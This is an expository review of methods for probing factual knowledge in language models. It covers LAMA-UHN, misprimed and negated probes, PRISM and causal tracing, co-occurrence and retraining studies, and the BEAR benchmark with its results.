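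LAMA-UHN also doesn't measure how many of BERT's answers were guesses. The person filter deletes an item whenever a guess from the name would have worked, even if the model had also learned the fact. It would delete the item about Jean Marais even for a model that had memorised his biography. The filters also miss some cues. The string filter would keep an item with the subject "French Senate" and the answer "France", because "French Senate" doesn't contain the string "France". The person filter relies on BERT's own associations, and a different model may link other names to other languages. Deleting items makes the average more trustworthy, but separating recall from name-based guesses in individual answers takes a different method, which a later section describes.

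### A misleading word before the sentence

In psychology, priming means that one stimulus affects the response to the next. Someone who has just seen the word "dog" is more likely to say "wolf" when asked for an animal. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tried to mislead BERT-large in this way. They put a wrong answer and a question mark before a LAMA sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and called the added word a misprime. A person would ignore the misprime and say "fly", but BERT-large predicted "talk".

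They used only items that BERT-large had answered correctly without a misprime, so its starting score was 100%. They chose the misprimes in four ways. The table shows the results for the largest group of T-REx items (7,034 items from relations where each subject has one answer but many subjects share it) and for 146 common-sense items from ConceptNet. Each example in the table is a misprime placed before "Munich is located in ___".

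| Misprime | Example | Fall on T-REx items (points) | Fall on ConceptNet items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1 | 52.1 |
| The right answer to another item in the relation | Somalia? | 48.3 | 59.6 |
| A wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly | Prussia? | 59.9 | 82.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? "Good to know." | 41.2 | 70.6 |

Even random words lowered BERT-large's score. Some of its original answers probably had only a narrow lead, and the test includes only items that it first got right, so a random change can lower the score but never raise it. The random words give a rough measure of this effect. On the T-REx items, a plausible wrong answer lowered the score by about 38 points more than a random word did, and much of the wrong answer's effect remained after 20 sentences of small talk.

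The misprimes shifted the model's probabilities by far more than was needed to reverse a close ranking. BERT-large first gave "Moscow" a log-probability of −1.2 as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, ahead of "Kiev" at −1.6. After the misprime "Kiev?", "Kiev" rose to almost 0 and "Moscow" fell to −6.1.

Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT may match a sentence to similar text it has read, including the words just before the blank, instead of recalling facts. However, their test only includes facts that BERT-large could supply when nothing distracted it, so the results are better evidence that context easily overrides what the model has learned than that it has learned nothing. The misprimed text is also strange. Someone who writes "Kiev?" and then a sentence about a birthplace could well be confirming the guess, and words often recur soon after they appear. Kassner and Schütze concede that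 their automatic misprimes are not very natural. In a better one that they wrote by hand, "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___", BERT filled the blank with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

### Adding "not"

Kassner and Schütze also created 42,867 negated sentences by inserting "not" or a similar word into LAMA's templates and questions. They compared each model's top answer for the negated sentence with its top answer for the original, assuming that the two sentences should never share a correct answer. Across the three groups of T-REx relations, BERT-large kept the same top answer for 22.7% to 54.2% of the items, and one version of ELMo, an older model, kept it for 56.5% to 89.4%.

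They also compared how the models ranked the whole vocabulary. For most relations, adding "not" to a sentence changed the ranking less than changing its subject did (for example, replacing Einstein with Newton in a sentence about Einstein's birthplace).

A model can change its answer when a sentence is negated and still give a bad one. Only 0.3% of BERT-large's answers about dates of birth stayed the same, but many of the new ones were nonsense. For "The capital of [X] is not ___", its top answers were "listed", "known" and "mentioned". Kassner and Schütze count these as correct because people seldom write sentences like "The capital of Italy is not Paris".

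This last example points to a weakness in the test. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) point out in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* that only a few words make an affirmative sentence true, while a huge number make the negated one true. Suppose a model gives "fly" a probability of 0.6 in "Birds can ___" (these numbers are invented). In "Birds cannot ___", it lowers "fly" to 0.05 and divides the other 0.95 equally among 1,000 true endings, such as "read" and "vote". Each gets less than 0.001, so "fly" is still the top answer, even though the model gives 95% of its probability to true endings.

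The log-probabilities that Kassner and Schütze published for eight example sentences don't fit this explanation well. In six of them, adding "not" left BERT-large's top answer unchanged and never lowered that answer's log-probability by more than 0.1. The log-probability of "fly" even rose, from −0.5 in "Birds can ___" to −0.3 in "Birds cannot ___". In these cases BERT-large did not spread its probability over the true endings, but eight hand-picked examples can't show whether that holds across all 42,867 sentences.

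A different defence is that people do write "Birds cannot fly". Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, give the examples of a remark by someone looking at an ostrich, a wrong option in a quiz, and a line of dialogue that another speaker contradicts. They add that people have less reason to write true statements such as "Birds cannot breastfeed". On this view, the model may process the negation correctly, but the prompt doesn't indicate that the sentence should state a general fact about birds.

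### Tests in which repeating the word is a contradiction

Gubelmann and Handschuh's solution was to put the relevant information in the text itself, as in "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___". World knowledge is irrelevant here, and many answers are acceptable, but "sail" is not. To make the test demanding, they chose verbs to which each model already gave a high probability for a person with that name and profession, along with some less likely ones. Their best model, a version of RoBERTa-large with further training on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences, repeated the verb about 8% of the time after a negated sentence and 52% after an affirmative one. With misprimes such as "Of course, many people like to sail", it wrongly repeated the verb at most 12% of the time.

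Kletz and colleagues tried to replicate the experiment and found that the two versions differed in more than the negation. The affirmative sentence was about someone who "tries to sail as often as possible", and the second sentence sometimes contained "really" or "does". After a negated sentence, BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb in 3.3% of cases when the next sentence used "likes to", but in 96.3% when it used "really does like to". Models also got credit for not repeating a verb that they wouldn't have repeated after the affirmative sentence either.

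In their own version, Kletz and colleagues start from text such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___". For each model, they keep only the combinations of name, profession and verb for which its top answer repeats the verb, so every model starts by repeating the verb 100% of the time. They then add a negation to one or both sentences or, as a control, add "very" before "happy". The table shows how often each model still repeated the verb.

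| Change to the text | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like to" (repeating is wrong) | 98.8% | 83.5% | 33.1% | 17.2% |
| "isn't happy to" (repeating is wrong) | 96.4% | 55.3% | 72.3% | 35.3% |
| Both negations (repeating is natural) | 98.5% | 90.3% | 87.9% | 56.5% |
| "very happy to" (repeating is natural) | 74.5% | 57.1% | 76.7% | 74.0% |

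"Very" changed BERT-base's answer more often than a negation did, so Kassner and Schütze were right about this model, even though their evidence was ambiguous. "Very" also lowered BERT-large's repetitions about as much as "isn't" did, which weakens the evidence that BERT-large handles negation better. RoBERTa-large clearly responds to negation, but some of its apparent success may come from a general tendency to avoid repeating a verb near a negation, because it also stopped repeating the verb in 43.5% of the cases with two negations, where the verb would have fitted.

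Kletz and colleagues also checked whether a model fails to connect "she" with Jessica. When they used the same name in both sentences, negating the first reduced RoBERTa-large's repetitions by 64.1 points. When the second sentence was about a different person, whose tastes the first sentence does not specify, the reduction was 1.9 points if the two people had the same gender and 10.8 if they did not. These results are what one would expect from a model that tracks who dislikes what.

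Other researchers have kept the isolated sentences and changed the scoring or the prompt. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) reuses negated LAMA but reports how often the top answer is wrong. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) accepts several answers as correct for a negated prompt when there are more than two options. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tries placing the affirmative sentence before the negated one, which makes the contrast explicit.

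### Negation in newer models

A tester can also avoid the problem of many true answers by comparing only two, one right for the affirmative sentence and one right for the negated sentence. *How Language Models Process Negation* does this with six causal models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The models ranked the right word higher in 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Some completed "An animal that cannot fly is a ___" with "bird".

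The study also measured the shift between the two prompts, as in the example of the glass and the pillow. In 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the preference towards the right word. The models were therefore not ignoring "not", but its effect was often too small to change the answer. (This measure counts any shift in the right direction, however slight.)

The researchers traced part of the problem to attention, the component that carries information from earlier words to the position of the blank. In the models' later layers, attention added support for words associated with the negated concept. Blocking it there raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral 7B. The researchers report the best result over all the layers at which they could start blocking, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Still, they suggest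 that the models were able to process negation in some of the prompts they answered wrongly.

The effect of model size on sensitivity to negation seems to have changed. According to the survey of earlier work in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), tests of GPT-3 and similar models in 2023 found that larger models were no more sensitive to negation, and sometimes less so, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. Yoon and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 3 with this training. When a question was negated, the smallest model repeated its original answer 61% of the time, the middle one 53% and the largest 37%.

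The open-ended questions also make failures clearer, because "Madrid" is a wrong answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" even though the question has many right answers. As the first section noted, even GPT-5.6 Luna gave such wrong answers about half the time. When the models did change their answers, 87% to 98% of the new ones were of the right type, such as another city, so the models had generally processed what the question was about.

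Yoon and colleagues found that models tend to have a favourite replacement for each type of answer, such as "Paris" for cities. This helps when the original answer is Madrid, but when the original answer is Paris, the favourite is the word the model should avoid. The models repeated their original answers considerably more often when those answers were also their favourites.

Training can make this habit worse while improving the score. On questions from the same source as the training examples, ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions raised the middle-sized Gemma model's share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.8%. But the model then gave the same answer to about 92% of the negated questions of a given type, up from 9%. When that stock answer was also the original answer, the model changed it only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2%. A negation test that counts only changed answers would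 not detect this problem, because a model can do well on most items by always naming the same wrong city.

### Stock phrases in machine-written items

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to write test items, which introduces another word cue. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, used ten models to write English exercises for American schools and collected automatic scores for 43,227 of them. To make a cloze item, a model writes a passage and then removes one important word. Language models tend to write common sequences of words, so the removed word is often the end of a stock phrase, as in "badge of ___". A reader can supply the word without understanding the passage.

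In a sample of 150 rejected cloze items, about 36% had the wrong level of difficulty, compared with 13% to 17% of rejected multiple-choice items, depending on the labelling method. Chen and colleagues report that the great majority of these cloze items were too easy, because a pupil could find the answer in the text or complete a familiar phrase. They don't give separate figures for the two causes.

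To fix this, they had the same model review its draft as a hostile critic. For medium and hard items, it had to read the two or three words before the blank and rewrite the sentence if an average speaker could complete the phrase without knowing the subject. They credit this rule with the largest reduction in any type of error. Another rule bans the answer from appearing anywhere before the blank, much like the string filter in LAMA-UHN.

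The evidence comes from automatic judges rather than pupils. Three other models re-scored a sample and agreed only weakly with the original evaluator about which items to accept. Chen and colleagues did not measure how predictable the removed words were, so their explanation is plausible but untested. A tester could check it by giving a model only the few words before the blank to see whether it still finds the answer.

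This kind of leak could be harder to remove from tests of language models than the template bias in LAMA. A LAMA template favours the same few answers for every subject, so balancing the answers removes most of the benefit of this bias. Each generated sentence has its own wording, which the model wrote with the answer already in place. A stock phrase in that wording points to the right answer for that item, even if every answer in the test is equally common.

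## PRISM and training-data experiments: telling recall from guessing

A language model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in ___" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren came from, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. LAMA-UHN's filters delete such items but do not show how the model reached a given answer. To find out, researchers have examined models' internal activity and have studied or changed their training text.

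### Sorting one model's answers

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the Lindgren example to introduce PRISM, a method for collecting sentences that a model completes in one of four ways. In generic language modelling, the model continues the text without stating a fact. In guesswork, it states a fact with low confidence. In heuristics recall, it relies on a rule of thumb, such as matching names to countries. In exact recall, it uses a fact it has learned. They built separate collections for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B because models differ in what they have learned.

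PRISM first checks whether each of the model's three most probable next words is the right type of answer. When the answer should be a place, "Sweden" passes and "the" fails.

Rewording the sentence then tests the model's confidence. An answer counts as confident if it is among the top three for at least five templates, and as a guess if it is there for only one. PRISM has five templates for birthplaces, including "Astrid Lindgren is originally from ___", so "Sweden" must be in the top three for all of them to count as confident. The bar is much lower for the country a work comes from, which has 16 templates.

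The last check is for cues that could have produced the answer without recall of the fact. One filter from LAMA-UHN flags an answer that appears in the subject's name, and another flags an answer that is among the model's top ten guesses from the name alone. A third filter, similar to the frame-only baseline, flags "Sweden" if it is among the top ten completions of "She was born in ___". Saynova and colleagues also use 2019 Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model is likely to have memorised facts about the subject.

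| Class | How the researchers collected it | Example from GPT-2 XL | Items for GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences, cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in *the*" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Little-known subjects, with an answer that appears for one template only | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in *Russia*" (correct answer: Berlin) | 3,282 |
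| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects, with a confident answer and one type of cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of *Ukraine*" | 8,352 |
| Exact recall | Well-known subjects, with a confident, correct answer and no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore*" | 1,322 |

Astrid Lindgren might not appear in any of these classes. If the name filter flags "Sweden", PRISM excludes her from exact recall, even if the model has learned her birthplace. It also excludes her from heuristics recall, which contains only invented subjects. Saynova and colleagues wanted clean examples of each class and did not try to classify every answer.

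Some of the exact-recall examples may also involve guessing. "Ong" is a common surname in Singapore, so the name may have helped GPT-2 XL answer. The filters miss some cues, because GPT-2 XL gave confident answers about invented people and places in 1,771 cases where no filter found a cue, and it cannot have memorised facts about subjects that do not exist. For example, it linked the invented Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL also covers only 191 facts, reworded to make 1,322 items.

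### What happens inside the model

Besides attention, each layer of these models has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. To find out which parts of a model matter for an answer, Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model. The first is normal. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, which usually makes the original answer less probable. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state, at one position and layer, to its value from the first run. The share of the lost probability that this recovers is

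recovered share = (P(restored) − P(noised)) / |P(normal) − P(noised)|

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.6 in the normal run, 0.1 with noise and 0.35 after one state is restored (invented numbers). Restoring that state recovers half of the lost probability, so it probably carries information that the answer depends on.

For exact recall, the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name mattered most. These MLPs had no special role for generic sentences, where late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most, as they did for guesses. For heuristics, causal tracing found no decisive location. A different technique, the logit lens, converts a component's output into the word it most strongly promotes. It showed that the final answer for heuristics emerged mainly from late MLPs at the end of the prompt.

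Saynova and colleagues also blocked attention from the last position to the subject's name, nine layers at a time. This reduced the answer's probability by up to about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic sentences. For heuristics, it caused almost no reduction. That makes sense when the template suggests the answer, but the reduction was also slight for answers based on names, which is puzzling because the model must get the name from somewhere. Saynova and colleagues say this needs more analysis.

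Mixing the classes can hide these differences. When Saynova and colleagues combined roughly equal numbers of guesses, heuristics and exact recall, causal tracing again pointed to the middle-layer MLPs, although two thirds of the items did not show that pattern when analysed separately. Earlier studies of how models recall facts may have had this problem. Many used 1,209 items from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. Saynova and colleagues found a possible cue in 510 of these, and only about 478 were both free of detected cues and about well-known subjects.

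They then trained a small classifier to predict an item's class from the causal-tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. It is not yet a reliable detector of recall, because every exact-recall item is about a well-known subject and every heuristics item is about an invented one, so the classifier may be detecting whether the name is familiar. The tracing results also changed when the researchers used answers to which the model gave a low probability.

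The locations may differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the end of the subject's name.

### Estimating the effect of word co-occurrence

Researchers can also trace an answer by looking for its source in the training text. A model might complete a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together, regardless of the words "was born in". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to measure how much such co-occurrence affects a model's predictions, without retraining the model.

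They drew a causal graph of their assumptions. In the graph, facts about the world influence how often a subject and an object appear together, and these counts influence which sentences people write. Those sentences form the training data, which shapes the model. The model and the test sentence together produce the prediction.

For each subject, the researchers compared the object that appears with it most often to the second most frequent one. In their corpus, the browser Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. If co-occurrence drives predictions, the model should answer "Apple" more often than "Google", even when the sentence is not about who made Safari. To test this, they wrote 194 "anti-patterns", such as "Safari was sold to ___", which call for the same type of answer but express a different relation.

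The most frequent object usually also has a higher count, so they sorted the pairs into five bands by count, from at most one shared sentence to more than 1,000. They then averaged over the bands:

P(model gives the object | do(most frequent)) = Σ P(model gives the object | most frequent, band) · P(band)

The same calculation for the runner-up gives a second probability, and the difference between the two is the estimated effect.

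The effect was 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 19.8 for BERT-large. It averaged 17.8 points across 25 versions of BERT-base that started from different random values, with little variation. It was only 5.8 points for a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained themselves. Which object appears most often with the template had a larger effect on that model than on BERT-base, at 16.6 points compared with 12.4.

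Two controls make the result more credible. A hypothetical model that always gives the correct answer would score only 0.2 on the co-occurrence measure, and untrained models scored between −0.1 and 0.5. However, Elazar and colleagues go too far when they interpret the 18.5 points as the share of BERT-base's predictions that rest on co-occurrence. That figure is an average difference between two kinds of object, over a set of sentences that includes many anti-patterns with no known answer.

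The estimate also depends on the graph being right. It will be biased if something outside the graph affects both the counts and the predictions, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be tested with their data. For example, they counted only names that share a sentence, but a model can also learn from names that appear in different sentences of the same article.

### Changing what the model trains on

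The most direct test is to change the training text and train the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this for short stretches of OLMo 2's training. OLMo 2 is a family of models whose developers publish their training data. The researchers identified facts that the 1B and 7B models learned at a particular point in training and went back to an earlier saved copy. In the next stretch of training data, they replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, then resumed training.

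The models learned fewer of the facts, but they still scored 31 to 67 points higher than always giving the most common answer would. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, the models no longer learned the facts. This second change affected 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 5% for the first. Neither change had much effect on accuracy on other facts. The models may still have learned something from co-occurrences earlier in training, because the researchers changed only one stretch of text.

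To test whether a model can use facts from English text to answer questions in Persian, Oji and colleagues removed facts from a whole stage of training. A correct answer in Persian could also come from the Persian training text or from a cue such as a Persian-sounding name, and they tried to rule out both possibilities.

They began with an English model of 572 million parameters and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, using five versions of the text. For comparison, they also tested the original English model and one trained only on Persian. The test had 500 facts across 20 relations. Each fact had four distractors, which were either random answers from the same relation or hard ones, such as other large Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian. The table shows accuracy in Persian.

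| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Hard distractors | Random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full text, with no earlier English training | – | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Full text | – | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without some random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
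| With neutral sentences in place of those about the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |

Removing random sentences had almost no effect, so the models did worse because they lost information about the subjects, not just text. With hard distractors, accuracy fell by 14.2 points when every sentence about the subject was removed, but by 6.6 points when only sentences mentioning both the subject and the answer were removed. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model also learns when the subject is in one sentence and the answer is in a neighbouring one.

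Much of the apparent transfer from English depended on easy distractors. After every sentence about the subjects was removed, the model beat the English-only model by 11.0 points with random distractors but only 6.4 with hard ones.

The choice of distractors even reversed the comparison between Persian and internationally famous subjects. Oji and colleagues checked how often this model was right in Persian on items it had answered correctly in English. With random distractors, it did better on Persian subjects (55.2%) than on internationally famous ones (48.7%), but with hard distractors it did much worse on Persian subjects (25.0% compared with 41.5%). A Persian name makes an Iranian city a good guess when the other options are Paris and Tokyo, but not when they are also Iranian cities. However, the 25.0% represents only about six of 24 facts, because the model answered few items about Persian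 subjects correctly in English.

Partial knowledge, as well as shallow cues, contributes to the gap between hard and random distractors. A model may have learned that a poet lived in Iran but not in which city, and this is enough to reject Paris.

### Does co-occurrence rule out knowledge?

Elazar and colleagues take a strong effect of co-occurrence as a sign that a model relies on shallow associations, except for facts that were not in the training text, where guessing from a name is sensible. But a model also learns facts from text in which the subject and the answer occur together, so a model that has learned them should show the effect too. Capitals had one of the largest effects in the study, 57.6 points, and they are also among the facts that BERT answers best.

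Other evidence suggests that co-occurrence helps models store facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a multilingual model more reliably recalled facts that appeared more often in its training text, both in English and in other languages. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how well a simple linear formula can reproduce the way a model gets from a subject to an answer. The quality of the fit correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appear together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects alone and 0.59 for answers alone.

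A better test uses facts for which the answer that appears most often with the subject is wrong. LAMA as a whole is not well suited to this. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) wrote a simple program that picks the answer that shares the most training documents with the subject. When they limited the options to the answers in each relation, the program got about 60% of LAMA's facts right, as many as GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

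GPT-J sometimes gives a wrong answer that appears with the subject in more documents than the right answer does. It gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who shares 246 documents with London but only 19 with Detroit, the right answer. It also gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs (5,167 shared documents) instead of Nokia (1,744). But only 38% of its errors were words with a higher count than the right answer, so co-occurrence does not explain most of them. A better test of knowledge is to count how often the model is right even though a wrong answer has a higher count.

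In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained existing models further on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. They used two kinds of training text. One stated each fact directly in ten wordings. The other gave several cities a colour each and then gave the colour of Andoria's capital, so that Andoria appeared with the wrong cities as often as with the right one.

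Llama 3 8B answered every simple question correctly after training on either text. However, when a question combined two facts ("Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?"), it scored 38.8% after the direct text and 92.5% after the indirect one. After training on the direct text, the model also gave "Copperton" about the same probability following "The capital city of Andoria is not" as it did when "not" was removed. A correct answer to a simple cloze item can therefore come from an association that the model cannot use for much else. These models learned a few dozen invented facts from a narrow set of sentences, so the results may not apply to facts that appear in many contexts in the pretraining data.

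Zhang and colleagues also undid this training in one group of layers at a time. The simple association depended mainly on the middle layers, while the more usable knowledge depended on the lowest third. This is in some tension with PRISM, where activity in the middle layers marks exact recall. The two studies used different models and methods, so they do not directly contradict each other, but middle-layer activity alone is not good evidence that a model can use a fact.

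Training text can also be wrong. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the incorrect solutions followed one consistent false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the combined probability, and the small shortfall from 50% came mostly from its length. The models had no preference for the truth when a falsehood was equally common and equally regular. (In a different experiment, with a rule that corrupted only one step, they did prefer the correct solution.)

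When the errors were random, the largest of these models preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of comparisons with a single wrong one, but the correct solution had 59.0% of the probability when compared with all possible errors together. Comparing it with one error at a time makes the preference look stronger than it was. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among 12 possible errors. Each error gets about 0.04, so the correct solution wins every comparison, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training text.

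### Which models researchers can study this way

Causal tracing and attention blocking require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot use them on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. PRISM's sorting requires only a list of the ten most probable next tokens.

Estimating co-occurrence requires the training text. Elazar and colleagues had to train their own RoBERTa because the original model's training data was not public. Kang and Choi also tested GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT but had to use counts from a public collection of text as a stand-in for OpenAI's data.

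Retraining has the strictest requirements. Nadkarni and colleagues needed copies of the model saved during training, the internal state of the training program at those points, and the training data in its original order. Even then, repeated runs on identical data gave slightly different results, so they averaged each result described above over five runs.

Outsiders testing a closed model can still reword a question, substitute an invented name, use harder distractors, or choose facts where public text suggests a wrong answer. These tests can show that an answer depends on a cue, but they cannot identify the text the model learned it from.

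## BEAR: balanced answer sets and chosen distractors

Wiland and colleagues built BEAR (Benchmark for Evaluating Associative Reasoning) as a replacement for LAMA. Like LAMA, it uses templates to turn Wikidata facts into sentences, but the model chooses from a fixed list of answers, and the researchers selected the facts to avoid LAMA's known faults.

### What BEAR changes

In LAMA, a masked model must predict a single token from its whole vocabulary. BEAR gives each relation a closed set of answers, such as the six continents for the relation about where places are. Because the tester compares the scores of complete statements, an answer can have any number of tokens, and the same test works for both causal and masked models.

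In BEAR, every answer within a relation is correct equally often. In LAMA's continent relation, by contrast, "Antarctica" is the correct answer 72% of the time. WIKI-UNI had already balanced the answers, but seven of its 41 relations supply more than half of its items. BEAR therefore also keeps most relations to about 150 items each.

LAMA has so many Antarctic items because random sampling from Wikidata picks up subjects like Umber Island, which few texts outside an encyclopedia mention. Such items favour models trained on Wikipedia. BEAR leaves out subjects and answers whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023.

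BEAR also requires each item to have a single right answer, so it leaves out relations such as shared borders. Two of the researchers reviewed 234 relations from an earlier test and removed two thirds of them, including those whose facts change often (such as where a person lives) or whose lists in Wikidata are incomplete (such as what an object is made of). In a manual check of 100 items from a larger version of BEAR, about 11% still had more than one right answer among the options, compared with 35% for LAMA's T-REx items.

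The last change is to use three templates per relation and average the scores. Some templates come from LAMA, and the researchers chose the others from a set that GPT-4 wrote.

The finished test has 7,731 items in 60 relations. In 46 of these relations, several subjects share each answer, and each item has 5 to 25 options. In the other 14, each subject has its own answer, and each item has 60 options. Random guessing scores 4.7%. The larger version has 40,916 items in 78 relations and includes less familiar subjects.

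BEAR only partly fixes LAMA's problem of answers that can be guessed from the subject's name. Wiland and colleagues removed subjects whose names resemble the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for a product made by Apple, but they don't describe a filter like LAMA-UHN's, which removes items that a model could guess from a person's name. Llama 2 13B gave a 60% probability to the statement that Kazım Ayvaz, a Turkish Olympic medallist, died in Turkey. The correct answer was Sweden, but the same guess would have been right for most Turkish athletes.

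### Scoring a statement with a masked model

For causal models, Wiland and colleagues use the sum of log-probabilities from the first section. For masked models, they use the pseudo-log-likelihood with Kauf and Ivanova's correction for split words:

PLL(statement) = Σ log p(token | all other tokens, except later pieces of the same word)

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Quito" into "Qui" and "to", and the options for "Quito is in ___" are Ecuador and Peru. The model processes five copies of each statement. All the numbers in the table are invented.

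| What the model sees | Token it must predict | Log-probability with "Ecuador" | Log-probability with "Peru" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ___ ___ is in [country] | Qui | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| Qui ___ is in [country] | to | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Quito ___ in [country] | is | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Quito is ___ [country] | in | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Quito is in ___ | the country | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Sum | | −4.3 | −7.6 |

Ecuador wins by 3.3, but only 1.3 of this comes from predicting the country. The other 2.0 comes from predicting the subject, because "Quito" is a less likely word in a sentence about Peru. This may be why accuracy fell significantly when Wiland and colleagues scored only the answer's tokens. Accuracy also tended to fall when they averaged the log-probabilities instead of adding them, because the last pieces of a long word are easy to predict and raise its average.

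### Results on BEAR

Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models. The table shows a selection, with scores averaged over the three templates.

| Model | Type | BEAR | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | causal | 66.9% | 42.0% |
| Mistral 7B | causal | 65.4% | 41.0% |
| OPT 30B | causal | 47.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters) | causal | 26.2% | 12.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 21.5% | 11.1% |
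| BERT-large | masked | 19.9% | 10.1% |
| BERT-base | masked | 18.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-2 (137 million parameters) | causal | 13.5% | 6.4% |
| Blind guessing | – | 4.7% | 2.5% |

Larger models did better within every family, and masked models did slightly better than causal ones of the same size. To check that the scores depend on what a model has read, the researchers also tested two versions of BioGPT, which has the design of GPT-2 but was trained only on titles and abstracts from the medical database PubMed. The BioGPT models scored 10.8% and 13.6%, more than twice as high as blind guessing but well below the 19.0% and 26.2% of two GPT-2 models trained on web text. Medical abstracts contain some of the facts, but part of the BioGPT models' margin over guessing could come from cues such as names.

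Changing the template made little difference to the overall scores, with a standard error of at most 1.3 points for any model. This is partly because the scores are averaged over 60 relations. On the capital-country relation, BERT-base scored 63% with "[X] is the capital of [Y]", 65% with "[X] serves as the capital of [Y]" and only 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". The Llama 2 models showed no such drop.

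Newer models do not always score higher. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, which added two templates per relation, the first Gemma 7B, from 2024, scored 62.4%, compared with 62.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 53.9% for Gemma 3 12B and 51.0% for Qwen3.5 9B.

The scoring method might be lowering the newer models' scores. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) turned the options of 88,910 multiple-choice questions into statements and tested 95 models. As the models grew, their accuracy in ranking the statements improved only slowly, while their accuracy when asked the questions directly rose steeply. But that study averaged over tokens, which BEAR does not do, and BEAR scores do rise steeply with size. The four Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, scored 15.5%, 23.6%, 40.5% and 53.9%. Another possible explanation is that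 some newer models of this size recall fewer of these facts.

### Bias and forgetting with a closed answer set

*LM-PUB-QUIZ* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2025) describes the software for running BEAR and reports new experiments. One is a version of the frame-only baseline for the relation about continents, with the subject replaced by phrases such as "it" or "the region". Mistral 7B favoured Europe even more strongly than GPT-2 did. With real subjects, however, Mistral was right 98% of the time and GPT-2 62%. A strong preference for one answer when the subject is missing is therefore poor evidence that a model is guessing, because knowledge about the subject can override that preference.

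In another experiment, they trained BERT-base further on scientific abstracts and measured how much factual knowledge it lost. When BERT filled the blank from its whole vocabulary, as in LAMA, its accuracy on T-REx fell by about 95%. When it ranked a closed set of options for the same facts, accuracy fell by about 60%. After the extra training, BERT's top completions of "The native language of Marie Curie is ___" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". It had picked up the style of abstracts, and testing it with an open vocabulary made this change in style look like lost knowledge.

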